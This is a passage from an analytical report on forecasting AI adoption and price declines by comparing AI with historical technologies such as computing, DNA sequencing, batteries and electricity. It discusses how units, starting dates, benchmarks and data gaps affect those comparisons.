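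Two of the rates match totals that TechSpot gives, which confirms that the comparisons use log rates. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of $\ln 100/33\approx0.14$. Computing became hundreds of billions of times cheaper over roughly 60 years from 1940, and a log rate of 0.43 sustained until 2001 implies a price fall of about 200 billion-fold.

### How much the reference series depend on their dates

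The computing series, like Nordhaus's, probably measures the cost of a computation. Nordhaus's log rates for the five decades from 1945 to 1995 average 0.44, almost the same as the implied 0.43. But his rates ranged from 0.22 to 0.74, so AI prices fell 3.5 to 12 times as fast as computing costs, depending on the decade used for comparison.

The comparison with DNA sequencing is similarly sensitive to the choice of data series. Farmer and Lafond's 13-year series has a log rate of 0.84, which would make AI's price decline three times as fast as sequencing's, instead of four. The MIT series, which stops in 2004, has a rate of 0.29, which would make it nine times as fast.

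The battery comparison looks more robust. *Ode to relentless engineering* (2026) notes that the size of the price drop depends on the dates chosen and on whether the prices are for single cells or complete packs. Cells cost thousands of dollars per kilowatt-hour in the early 1990s and less than $100 by 2024. Packs for electric cars became about 90% cheaper from 2008 to 2023, a log rate of 0.15 per year. AI prices fell 17 times as fast as pack prices, close to the figure of 18.

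Ending the electricity series in 1973 probably makes the price decline look faster than it would over a longer period. An oil crisis began that year, and electricity later became more expensive in many countries. A longer series would likely show a slower average decline, making AI's lead look larger.

The four donors' rates are also averages over decades, while AI's covers about three years. Averages over short windows vary much more than those over long ones, so an old technology might rival AI's rate over some three-year window even if its long-run average does not. DNA sequencing gives a rough test. Farmer and Lafond estimated its yearly noise at 0.83, so if shocks are independent, its average rate over three years should have a standard deviation of $0.83/\sqrt3\approx0.48$. AI's rate is about 3.6 standard deviations above the sequencing average of 0.84. If shocks carry over from year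 to year as strongly as Farmer and Lafond's pooled data suggest, the gap shrinks to about 2.8 standard deviations. A lucky choice of window is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The AI price series is less reliable before 2023. Roodman and Bye say in one place that the 13-fold rate covers the past five years, but they measured benchmark prices over only three. For the earlier period they rely on coarser evidence going back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

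Older data from Epoch AI support the longer claim. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is about tenfold a year, close to the later estimate, though it doesn't account for how many tokens each model used.

### Why other estimates differ

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from almost nothing to 900-fold a year.

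| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Log rate | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Up to early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | −2.2 to −6.8 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | −2.56 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Running a benchmark, adjusted for the score | −1.6 to −2.3 | 5- to 10-fold |
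| Zhu, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens from all benchmarked models | −0.51 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, same models only | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens from each existing model | −0.07 | 1.07-fold |

The 900-fold figure seems to come from a very short record. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 that December. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the prices of only four models. That trend falls about 53-fold over the seven months, equivalent to about 900-fold over a full year. The record also covers the first months after a model reached that level of performance, when prices fall fastest. Prices mostly fell more slowly at the levels Epoch AI could follow for longer.

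The same study found that the price of matching the original GPT-4 on this exam fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 scored only 33%, and guessing among the four answers would average 25%, so this decline is weak evidence about the price of expert-level science.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs, as Roodman later did. They combined archived token prices with the number of tokens each model used, then fitted

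$$\ln(\text{cost of run})=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln\frac{S}{1-S}+\beta_2t+\varepsilon,$$

where $S$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $\beta_2$ is the log rate at a constant score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When the researchers included every model, prices fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two.

They give three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's from 2025. First, newer models use more tokens. If tokens become 40 times cheaper but a model needs eight times as many, the cost of an answer falls only fivefold. Second, their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. Third, their data include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

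The first reason cannot explain the remaining gap between their 5- to 10-fold and Roodman's 13-fold, since both count tokens. The different periods probably matter more, because Roodman's data include mid-2026, when GPT-5.6 Luna appeared and the FrontierMath price dropped.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers divided the fall in hardware prices out of the price trend for these models. They attribute the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. On a log scale, that is between half and two thirds of the overall decline.

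Prices fell fastest for the best models. The cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Models reached the high scores most recently, so this may be the same pattern as the slowdown that Roodman and Bye describe.

Even the choice of regression can change the estimated rate of decline. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* estimates how long costs take to halve on the programming benchmark Aider Polyglot. On the same data, an ordinary regression gives a halving time of 2.43 months, or a fall of about 31-fold a year, while a regression with the two variables swapped gives 1.03 months, or about 3,200-fold a year.

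### An index for the whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how the price of a token changed at constant capability, using a hedonic index, a method statistical agencies use for computers and other fast-changing products. Zhu collected 21,024 listed prices and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability. The estimated price fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% a year.

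The average listed price of these models rose slightly, at a log rate of 0.07. The quality-adjusted price fell only because newer models were more capable, which contributed about −0.58 to the log rate. An index that compares each model only with its own earlier price misses nearly all of this fall, because developers mostly offer better value by releasing new models rather than cutting the prices of old ones.

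At Zhu's rate, AI would be getting cheaper only slightly faster than computing did and more slowly than DNA sequencing did. So whether AI is outside the range of its donor technologies depends partly on how a researcher defines the price of AI.

Zhu's index and Roodman's series suit different buyers. A company that switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears gets roughly Roodman's 13-fold fall in price, while one that stays with the same model gets almost no reduction. Zhu's adjusted index covers all the models on offer, including many that a buyer who cared only about cost would never choose. Even for the cheapest models at each level of capability, prices fell more slowly in Zhu's data than in the threshold studies, though those studies cover different periods and scores.

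Donor series can involve the same choice without making it obvious. For example, a historical electricity price is usually an average of what customers paid, so comparing it with the price of the cheapest AI model on the market favours AI.

### Benchmark scores and useful work

Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are "an imperfect proxy for what AI actually costs in the market" and caution against treating the figures as exact. One problem is contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. A small, cheap model trained on the answers can then match a larger one that solves the questions without them, so the price of the score falls faster than the price of the ability.

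Zhu used a statistical check that could cover nine benchmarks and found signs consistent with contamination in six of them. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated log rate by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. The same correction does not apply to Roodman's measure because it uses a different scale. Still, the result shows that a benchmark can rank models correctly but give a poor estimate of how fast they are getting cheaper.

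A second problem is that most work involves more than answering exam questions. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary commented that real tasks also involve retries, checking and a person who approves the result, and expected the cost of completed work to fall much more slowly. For example, if a task requires $1 of AI and $4 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total from $5 to about $4.08, or 18%. The saving would be larger if better models also needed less checking.

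Zhu tried to measure the price of completed tasks and could not establish any quality-adjusted decline. This is not evidence against Roodman's estimate, because Zhu's tasks still came from a benchmark suite, the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data.

### Subsidised prices

Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked Roodman and Bye how they accounted for AI companies' losses. If investors cover part of the cost, falling prices may partly reflect larger subsidies rather than cheaper technology.

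A subsidy would make prices fall faster than costs only if it grew, because a constant subsidy lowers the first and last prices by the same proportion. Suppose companies charged twice their costs at the start of a three-year period and half their costs at the end. Prices would then have fallen four times as much as costs, so a 13-fold yearly fall in price would correspond to an 8-fold yearly fall in cost. For costs to have fallen only fivefold a year, companies that started by charging exactly their costs would have to end up charging about 6% of them.

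The open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues studied are a better check on the effect of subsidies, because many companies sell access to them and have less reason to sell at a loss. Prices for these models fell only slightly more slowly than prices for closed models, so subsidies may inflate the AI figure somewhat but probably don't account for most of it.

*The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) makes a stronger version of the argument, comparing AI companies to drug dealers who give away the first dose and later raise the price. A sudden end to subsidies would hurt customers, but it would have little effect on a long-range forecast if prices kept falling at the current pace. If prices tripled overnight, a 13-fold yearly decline would reverse the increase in about five months.

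A customer who always buys the most advanced model can also face rising bills while the price of a fixed benchmark score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Four hand-picked technologies

The title of Roodman and Bye's summary compares AI with "any other transformative technology", but in the text they write only that AI's price decline "seems" to be faster. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) drops this qualification and calls the decline faster than that of any such technology in history, which four series cannot establish. Tabarrok credits the report to Emberson and Roodman.

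Larger collections make the ranking more convincing. DNA sequencing, at 0.84, is the fastest of the 66 cost series that Our World in Data publishes, and no domain in the MIT collection exceeds 0.65. AI would rank first on Roodman's measure whichever four of these technologies the report had used.

The size of AI's lead depends much more on the choice of comparison technology. AI's rate is 17 times that of the median MIT domain, which makes lithium batteries a fairly typical comparison and DNA sequencing and computing exceptional ones. Computing is also an input to AI. Cheaper computation lowers the price of an AI answer, and better algorithms lower it further by reducing the number of computations needed, so it is unsurprising that AI's price has fallen faster than the price of computing.

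None of the four technologies is software, although much of the decline in AI prices comes from better algorithms. The highest rate of improvement that Singh, Triulzi and Magee predicted from patents is 216% a year. AI's rate is about 2.2 times that, or only 1.2 times if the 216% is a log rate. Those predictions are too uncertain to show that software has ever matched AI's pace, but they suggest that a comparison with other software might show a much smaller gap than one with batteries or electricity.

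## Making the units comparable

A forecaster who expects AI to spread "like the computer" has to choose which measure of computers to use. CHAT counts machines. HATCH has separate series for home computers and microcomputers, and Our World in Data's *Technology adoption by households in the United States* charts the percentage of homes. The cost datasets track the cost of transistors, memory chips or a single calculation. These measures all describe one technology, but they change at very different speeds.

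### One technology, several speeds

The table converts some of the measures to log rates and gives the time each would take to double or halve at that rate. The figures for calculators, computations and the price indexes come from Nordhaus, and those for transistors and memory chips come from Farmer and Lafond. Greene and colleagues report steepness by category, and their digital category presumably includes HATCH's two computer series.

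| Measure | Period | Log rate | Years to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating machines ever built | 1900–1920 | +0.24 | 2.9 |
| Digital technologies in HATCH, early growth (median) | Varies | +0.26 | 2.7 |
| Price of a transistor | 38 years | −0.50 | 1.4 |
| Price of a memory chip | 37 years | −0.45 | 1.5 |
| Computers and peripherals, US price index | 1969–2004 | −0.19 | 3.7 |
| Personal computers, US price index | 1990–2004 | −0.29 | 2.4 |
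| Cost of a standard computation | 1850–2006 | −0.19 | 3.6 |
| Cost of a standard computation | 1990–2002 | −0.58 | 1.2 |

Adoption of a technology can grow quickly while its price barely falls. By Nordhaus's estimates, manufacturers had built about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, a 111-fold increase. Over the same period, the cost of a calculation fell by only about 1% a year.

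Equal rates can also mislead. The cost of a computation since 1850 and the government's price index for computers and peripherals both fell at a log rate of 0.19. But the cost of a computation barely changed for almost a century and then fell steeply, while the index covers 35 years of electronic computers and tracks the price of the whole machine.

A change of unit can also look like a change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts estimates that computing power per dollar, measured in instructions or arithmetic operations per second, grew tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century. For the last six to eight years of that period, it estimates a much slower rate, tenfold every 10 to 16 years, but uses theoretical peak speed or Passmark benchmark scores. Coyle and Hampton found a slowdown that began only in the mid-2010s, and some of the difference could come from the units.

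The share of households with a computer grows more slowly than the number of computers once families buy a second one. Suppose half of households have one computer, and ten years later three quarters have two each. The share of households with a computer has grown at a log rate of 0.04 a year, while the number of computers per household has grown at 0.11.

The starting years also differ. Nordhaus begins in 1850 with clerks who calculated by hand. Comin and colleagues date the personal computer to 1973, when Intel microprocessors were first used in computers, although their first American figure is for 1981. Nordhaus mentions three other possible dates for the personal computer: 1950 for the Simon, 1976 for the Apple I and 1981 for the IBM PC.

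### What each conversion keeps

Every conversion makes some series comparable by throwing information away.

| Conversion | What it makes comparable | What it discards | What is left to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use per person | Countries of different sizes, for one technology | The split between number of users and use per user | A trajectory, still in the technology's own unit |
| Percentage of adopters | Levels of adoption across technologies | Intensity of use and quality | A trajectory with a known ceiling |
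| Usage lag | How far countries trail a benchmark country | Level, ceiling and the benchmark country's own path | One number per country and year |
| Growth duration | Speed of S-curves in any unit | Level, ceiling, timing and departures from the curve | One number |
| Log rate | Speed of change in any unit | Level, timing and, once averaged, shape | One number, or a trajectory if kept year by year |
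| Years of earlier progress | Size of jumps in any unit | Level, date and the size of the improvement itself | One number per jump |

Synthetic control matches trajectories, so usage lags, growth durations and years of earlier progress cannot serve as donors. They can still help a forecaster judge whether a result is plausible.

Published log rates are usually averages, but a forecaster with yearly data can keep the whole path. If $y_j$ is donor $j$'s series and $s_j$ its starting year, the indexed series at age $a$ is

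$$z_j(a)=\ln y_j(s_j+a)-\ln y_j(s_j).$$

This removes the unit and the starting level but keeps the shape. It also makes every later value depend on the first recorded figure. If that figure is 20% too low, every later $z_j$ is too high by 0.22. Early figures are often the least reliable, so it may be safer to use an average of the first few years as the base.

Steepness and average growth are easy to confuse. Between 10% and 90% of the ceiling, use grows ninefold, so its average log rate is

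$$\frac{\ln 9}{\Delta T}=\frac{k\ln 9}{\ln 81}=\frac{k}{2}.$$

Greene and colleagues use this conversion to check their results against an earlier study of energy technologies. A series with a steepness of 0.26 grows at nearly 26% a year at first but averages 13% over its main period of growth. Anyone who compares AI's early growth with a donor's average growth would think AI was spreading twice as fast, even if the two curves were identical.

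Confusing ordinary percentages with log rates causes similar trouble. Nordhaus gives most growth rates as logs but writes that the fastest supercomputer improved by 87% a year between 1993 and 2006. The speeds behind that figure, 59.7 and 280,600 billion operations per second, imply a log rate of 0.63, or an ordinary increase of about 88%. Reading 87% as a log rate would turn a 4,700-fold improvement into one of more than 100,000-fold.

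### Choosing a starting date

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* measures adoption lags from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. Data on use can show when the technology arrived, but not when it was invented, and moving the invention date by ten years changes the technology's lags by ten years.

Personal computers reached the average country in 1987, 14 years after the 1973 starting date, which is the same lag as for cell phones. Counting from Simon in 1950 makes the lag 37 years, the same as for electric cars. Counting from the IBM PC in 1981 makes it six years, the same as for the internet. A forecaster who expects AI to reach most countries within about five years would therefore consider the personal computer a close donor if the lag is counted from 1981, but a very poor one if it is counted from 1950.

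The paper mixes several kinds of date. It dates electric cars from a General Motors prototype but fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks from their commercial launch in 2009, which gives 4G a lag of only two years. The only technologies it dates after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, all dated from launch. Dating them this way may exaggerate the paper's finding that adoption lags have shrunk much faster since 1990.

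The starting date can also default to the first year of data, in which case the lag depends on when record-keeping began. This seems to have happened with electric cars, whose average lag of 37 years, with a standard deviation of just one year, runs from 1973 to 2010, the first year of the data. For tractors and fertiliser, the median lags from invention both end in 1961, probably because the UN's agricultural figures begin then.

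Usage lags have a related problem. In the 2007 revision of their working paper, Comin and colleagues assume that American use of a technology was zero in the year it was invented, and they interpolate linearly from there to the first recorded figure. This raises the longest possible lag for personal computers in 2002 from 21 years to 29. A third of the countries had fewer computers per person in 2002 than the United States had in 1981, the first year with American data, so their lags depend on the interpolated figures.

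The choice of date can change the forecast as well as the match. Suppose the cost of a new technology has fallen at a log rate of 0.20 for ten years, and the possible donors are solar modules and computing. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's average rate for solar, treated as constant, and Nordhaus's rates for computing.

| Donor and starting date | Log rate of decline, first ten years | Distance from 0.20 | Fall in cost over the next ten years |
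|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, any year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.7-fold |
| Computing from 1850 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.1-fold |
| Computing from 1945 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 70-fold |
| Computing from 1975 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1,700-fold |
| Computing from 1985 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 440-fold |

Solar is the closer donor unless the computing series starts in 1975, about when the first personal computers appeared. With that start date, computing fits almost perfectly, and the forecast changes from a threefold fall to a 1,700-fold fall.

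For adoption, the date of first sale is usually the most sensible starting point, because the public can't adopt a product before anyone sells it. Another option is to start every series at a fixed level of use, such as 5% of households. This avoids arguments about the date of invention, but it discards the time a technology took to reach that level and excludes any technology that never did. It also works only for series with the same denominator.

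It is better to fix one rule for setting the donors' starting years before looking at how well they fit AI, then repeat the forecast with a second rule and report both results. If the forecaster instead picks the best-fitting year for each donor, 50 donors with ten possible starting years each become 500 candidates, and some will fit by luck. Comin and Mestieri found a common curve across countries, which gives some support for shifting the starting year within a single technology, but no such result covers different technologies.

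### People, households, firms and tasks

The same adoption can look nearly complete or barely begun, depending on the denominator. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with ten workers each and ten firms with 1,000 workers each. If only the ten large firms adopt AI, adoption is 10% of firms, but those firms employ 92% of workers. If AI does 5% of the tasks at those firms, and every worker in the economy has the same number of tasks, AI does about 4.6% of all tasks.

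The share of firms could also level off decades before the share of tasks does, so a donor series on firms may be a very poor guide to how much work AI does.

Sometimes the denominator matters little. Comin and colleagues measured tractors both per person and per farm worker and got very similar usage lags, though the figures on farm workers covered far fewer countries. For most technologies, a forecaster has only one denominator and can't make this check.

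The same label can have different definitions. Comin and Hobijn describe the cell phone series in CHAT as a count of users, while Comin and colleagues describe theirs as a count of phones, and both credit the World Bank. A person with two phones counts once under the first definition and twice under the second.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* finds that developing countries use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced economies on average, but 4G at 135%. The paper treats the 4G figure as evidence that poorer countries have leapfrogged ahead, but a change in what is measured may explain it. The 4G data count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. The paper's method also adjusts for income, which can make full coverage in a poor country look like unusually intensive use.

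### Quality change and inflation

A unit can keep its name while the product it counts improves. Farmer and Lafond's data include black-and-white televisions, whose price fell at a log rate of 0.07. They acknowledge that televisions became much better over time, so the price of a television of a given quality must have fallen faster. They wanted to correct such series, but that would have taken too much work, and dropping every questionable one would have left them with little data.

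Even a kilowatt-hour of electricity isn't a perfectly constant product. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer raises its price without changing the unit. Transistors improved too. Nordhaus estimates that computer performance grew 18% a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law for chip density would indicate. If that is a log rate, as most of Nordhaus's are, the gap compounds to about 31-fold over 19 years.

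The best AI price series hold performance fixed, but many donor series do not. Leaving out performance gains makes those donor technologies appear to have improved more slowly than they did, which exaggerates AI's lead.

Counts of machines hide even larger changes. The median computer in Nordhaus's data for the 1990s was 268 times as powerful as the median for the 1980s, but each counts as one machine in CHAT. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* found that the average mainframe in use between 1968 and 1983 improved as fast as the best available, at most six to seven years behind it. A forecaster can therefore estimate growth in total computing capacity by adding the log growth in the number of machines to the log growth in power per machine. The same method would work for AI, with queries in place of machines, if researchers agreed on how to measure what a query accomplishes.

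Even modern benchmarks can give different estimates of quality improvement. Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months and found yearly improvements of 24% on one and 38% on the other. The benchmarks' publishers could not explain the gap. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 20 percentage points. AI price trends based on a few months of benchmark scores deserve the same caution.

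Adjusting for inflation matters most for technologies whose prices fall slowly. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a 312-fold fall. Adjusting for inflation makes the fall about 2,330-fold and raises the annual log rate of decline from 0.10 to 0.14. For AI, whose price falls at an annual log rate of about 2.56, removing 3% inflation changes the rate by about 1%. For electricity, whose inflation-adjusted rate is 0.05, failing to remove 3% inflation would hide more than half of the decline.

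Nordhaus's figures may contain a slip of this kind. In one passage, the government's price index for computers falls by 23% a year relative to general inflation from 1969 to 2004, but the accompanying table gives 18.7%. The gap is close to the average US inflation rate in those years, so the table's figure may not be adjusted for inflation. Over 35 years, the two rates imply falls of about 3,100-fold and 700-fold.

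Costs can also be measured against wages instead of a price index. Relative to an hour of labour, computation has become 73 trillion times cheaper since 1850, about ten times the fall relative to prices in general. Nordhaus sees an advantage in using wages, partly because a general price index includes the price of computers. Wages are also the better choice for forecasting when AI will undercut human workers, as long as the forecaster adjusts the donors in the same way.

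Annual prices can also cover different periods. According to Our World in Data, the DNA sequencing series uses a single month's figure for each year, while Farmer and Lafond note that many of their series are yearly averages. Averaging can make successive changes look correlated even when the price moves at random. AI prices usually come from price lists on particular dates, so a forecaster should average them over each year before comparing their fluctuations with those of most donors.

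### Which series can share a pool

Donors should be chosen to match the AI series. A donor qualifies if someone could collect the same kind of figure for AI, with the same denominator, and if the donor's record needs only rescaling, an inflation adjustment and a new starting date. A donor that first needs a fitted curve, a regression or a judgement about its earlier trend should stay outside the pool, but it can still serve as a check.

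A donor pool for forecasting the share of households that use AI can combine Our World in Data's household series with any series in HATCH or the Oxford compilation that also measures a share of households. Series on individuals, firms or network coverage need separate pools.

To forecast how much AI will be used, a forecaster can combine CHAT, its 2022 update and the quantity series in HATCH after removing duplicates and converting each series to an indexed logarithm of use per person. The forecaster should keep counts of machines separate from amounts of output, because output per machine can change.

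Suitable donors for the price of a fixed level of AI performance include Nordhaus's cost of computation, the Performance Curve Database's series with stable units, and the nine MIT metrics that include cost. Price indexes for whole computers and the prices of television sets are better donors for the price of an AI subscription, which also covers a changing product.

Forecasts from separate pools can be checked against each other because spending equals price times quantity, but they should not be averaged. If one pool implies that AI's price will fall at a log rate of 1.0 a year and another that use will grow at 1.5, spending must grow at 0.5, or about 65% a year. If customers could not plausibly increase their spending that fast, at least one forecast is wrong.

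## Gaps that limit a composite forecast of AI

### Technologies that failed

Consistent units don't help with technologies that have no data series. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that HATCH includes only technologies with public adoption data, which favours those that reached the market. They present their results as patterns among technologies that reach the market, not as evidence about which ones will.

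Missing data on inventions that fail before launch matters less for some AI forecasts than for others. Someone forecasting the use of household robots needs to know how many inventions fail before launch, but someone forecasting chatbot use doesn't, because chatbots already have a market.

Technologies also stall after launch, and HATCH contains more evidence of this than its published results show. The 4,240 national series that Greene and colleagues filtered out include declines, cases where growth stopped and later resumed, and bad fits. A forecaster could search them for technologies that stalled in one country while spreading in others. Nuclear power is a likely example, since it came to supply most of France's electricity while Italy closed its plants after a 1987 referendum. The search would give a rate of stalling, but only for technologies that succeeded somewhere.

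For inventions that failed everywhere, the best sources so far are the MIT patent data and Sempere's list of 50 technologies from Wikipedia. Neither records adoption year by year, so they can't supply donors, but they can help a forecaster choose a probability of failure to apply after calculating the composite. Suppose the composite predicts that 60% of firms will use a particular AI product in ten years, and the forecaster sees a one in four chance that adoption stalls at 20%. The average forecast is then 50%, but reporting the two outcomes separately is more informative.

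Survivorship affects prices too. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell significantly for the technologies in their database. If demand for AI shrank, these donors would be almost no guide to how its price would change, and a composite would probably predict too steep a decline.

Greene and colleagues warn that the older technologies in HATCH may be more complex and radical than the newer ones, because digital records have made it easy to track even minor recent products. Some of the apparent acceleration in adoption since 1743 could therefore reflect a change in which technologies were recorded. A forecaster who regards AI as a radical technology should be reluctant to compare it only with recent entries, which are also the fastest to be adopted.

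### Six years of AI data

AI would not qualify as a donor in the main collections. Greene and colleagues required at least ten data points, and Nagy and colleagues required ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. Roodman and Bye date the commercial use of large language models to November 2021, so a yearly adoption series starting then would have at most six values by the end of 2026 and would reach its tenth in 2030. Roodman's price series starts in 2023 and will not cover ten years until 2033. To meet the requirement for production figures, it would also need a yearly count of the questions the models answered.

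With so few observations, many different composites fit equally well. Suppose AI use has grown fourfold in four years, and the pool has three donors:

| Donor | Growth after 4 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| B | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| C | 6-fold | 30-fold |

Donor B alone matches AI exactly and predicts 8-fold growth after ten years, but an equal mixture of A and C matches AI just as well and predicts 16.5-fold growth. With 50 donors and four values to match, the weights can vary in up to 45 independent directions without affecting the fit.

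Software that reports a single best composite does not show how much the forecast varies among composites that match AI about equally well. A forecaster can find this range by searching for the lowest and highest forecasts among them. The search is easy because the forecast is a linear function of the donors' weights. A wide range would mean that the donors had added little information.

A short record mostly adds uncertainty, but it may also lead forecasters to overestimate the pace of change, because people tend to start tracking a technology when it is moving quickly. When Epoch AI published its 2025 estimates of AI price trends, it cautioned that the fastest declines had occurred in the most recent year and might not last. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. A forecaster can estimate a growth rate from that increase, but not when growth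 will slow.

### Prices outside the donors' range

A weighted average of Roodman's four comparison technologies cannot match the fall in AI prices, even with more years of data. Their annual log rates of decline run from 0.05 for electricity to 0.64 for DNA sequencing, against 2.56 for AI. No weighted average can fall faster than its fastest donor, so the best available match puts all the weight on DNA sequencing. Over three years, the price of that composite falls about 7-fold, while AI's falls about 2,200-fold. Using Farmer and Lafond's faster sequencing series, with a rate of 0.84, increases the composite's fall to about 12-fold. Tracking an older level of AI performance narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the price of a level first reached two years ago still falls at a log rate of about 1.5.

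The resulting forecast would almost certainly predict too slow a fall in price, at least at first. A rate of 0.64 implies a 600-fold fall from AI's current price over ten years. AI's own rate implies a fall of about 140 billion-fold, which is hard to take seriously. We can't determine from the donors where between these figures the actual fall will lie.

One response is to match the shape of AI's price path and ignore its speed. If $z_j(a)$ is the change in donor $j$'s log price by age $a$, this can mean either of two things:

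$$z_{\text{AI}}(a)\approx\beta\sum_j w_jz_j(a)\qquad\text{or}\qquad z_{\text{AI}}(a)\approx\sum_j w_jz_j(\kappa_ja).$$

The version on the left multiplies every donor's change by the same factor $\beta$, which assumes that AI keeps its lead over the donors indefinitely. If the composite's log rate halved in its fifteenth year, AI's would also halve in its fifteenth year, from a 13-fold fall per year to a 3.6-fold fall.

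The version on the right compresses each donor's timeline by a factor $\kappa_j$, so that one year of AI corresponds to four years of DNA sequencing or 54 years of electricity. This assumes that everything behind the donor's progress happens faster for AI, including building factories and power plants, which seems unlikely. It also uses up the donors' records very quickly.

| Donor | Years of price data | AI's relative speed | Years of AI covered |
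|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Just over 20 | 4 | About 5 |
| Computing | 61 | 6 | 10 |
| Lithium batteries | 33 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Electricity | About 100 | 54 | 1.9 |

AI's price series already covers about three years. On the faster clock, the data for batteries and electricity end before AI's present age. The DNA sequencing data allow a forecast of about two more years, and the computing data allow seven.

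Neither version works well until AI's price path has a distinctive shape. A straight line on a log scale matches any other straight line after rescaling, so with only a few years of steady decline, noise would determine the weights. It seems better to start from AI's own trend and use the donors to judge how much rates of decline change over a decade. Composites suit measures on which AI lies within the donors' range better, such as the share of households that use it.

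### Software and mental work

AI may look exceptional partly because researchers have measured so little software. Greene and colleagues analysed 1,750 series, of which 197 (11%) are digital. Nagy and colleagues sort their database into chemicals, hardware, energy and "other", with no category for software or services.

The direction of the resulting bias depends on what is being forecast. A composite of physical products probably underestimates how quickly people will try a chatbot, but it could easily overestimate how quickly firms will automate office work. Firms may have to settle who is responsible for mistakes, for example, and none of the adoption collections measures how long that takes.

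Nordhaus's computing series comes closest to a history of automated mental work, since it begins with clerks who calculated by hand. But it measures the cost of calculation, not the share of calculations that machines took over. Historians could probably construct better donors, such as the share of telephone calls connected without an operator or the share of tax returns prepared with software. A few series like these might improve a forecast of AI at work more than another hundred series on appliances.

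### The length of task AI can complete

One of the most closely watched measures of AI, the time horizon, has no historical counterpart. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, uses it to estimate how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

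Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year, or a log rate of 2.3. In METR's original data for 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, a log rate of 1.2. Even the slower rate exceeds every measured rate in the cost and performance collections.

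People rated earlier machines by speed, output or cost. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, and agents usually finish them much faster than a human would. It therefore differs from an aeroplane's range, which reflects how long the plane can keep doing one thing. A forecaster could compare the growth rates of the two, but there is little reason to expect the time horizon to follow the history of aircraft range.

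Time horizons are also an uneven unit of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the easier range by early 2025, so it may have inflated earlier growth but doesn't explain the rapid growth since.

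The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The data are particularly weak for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

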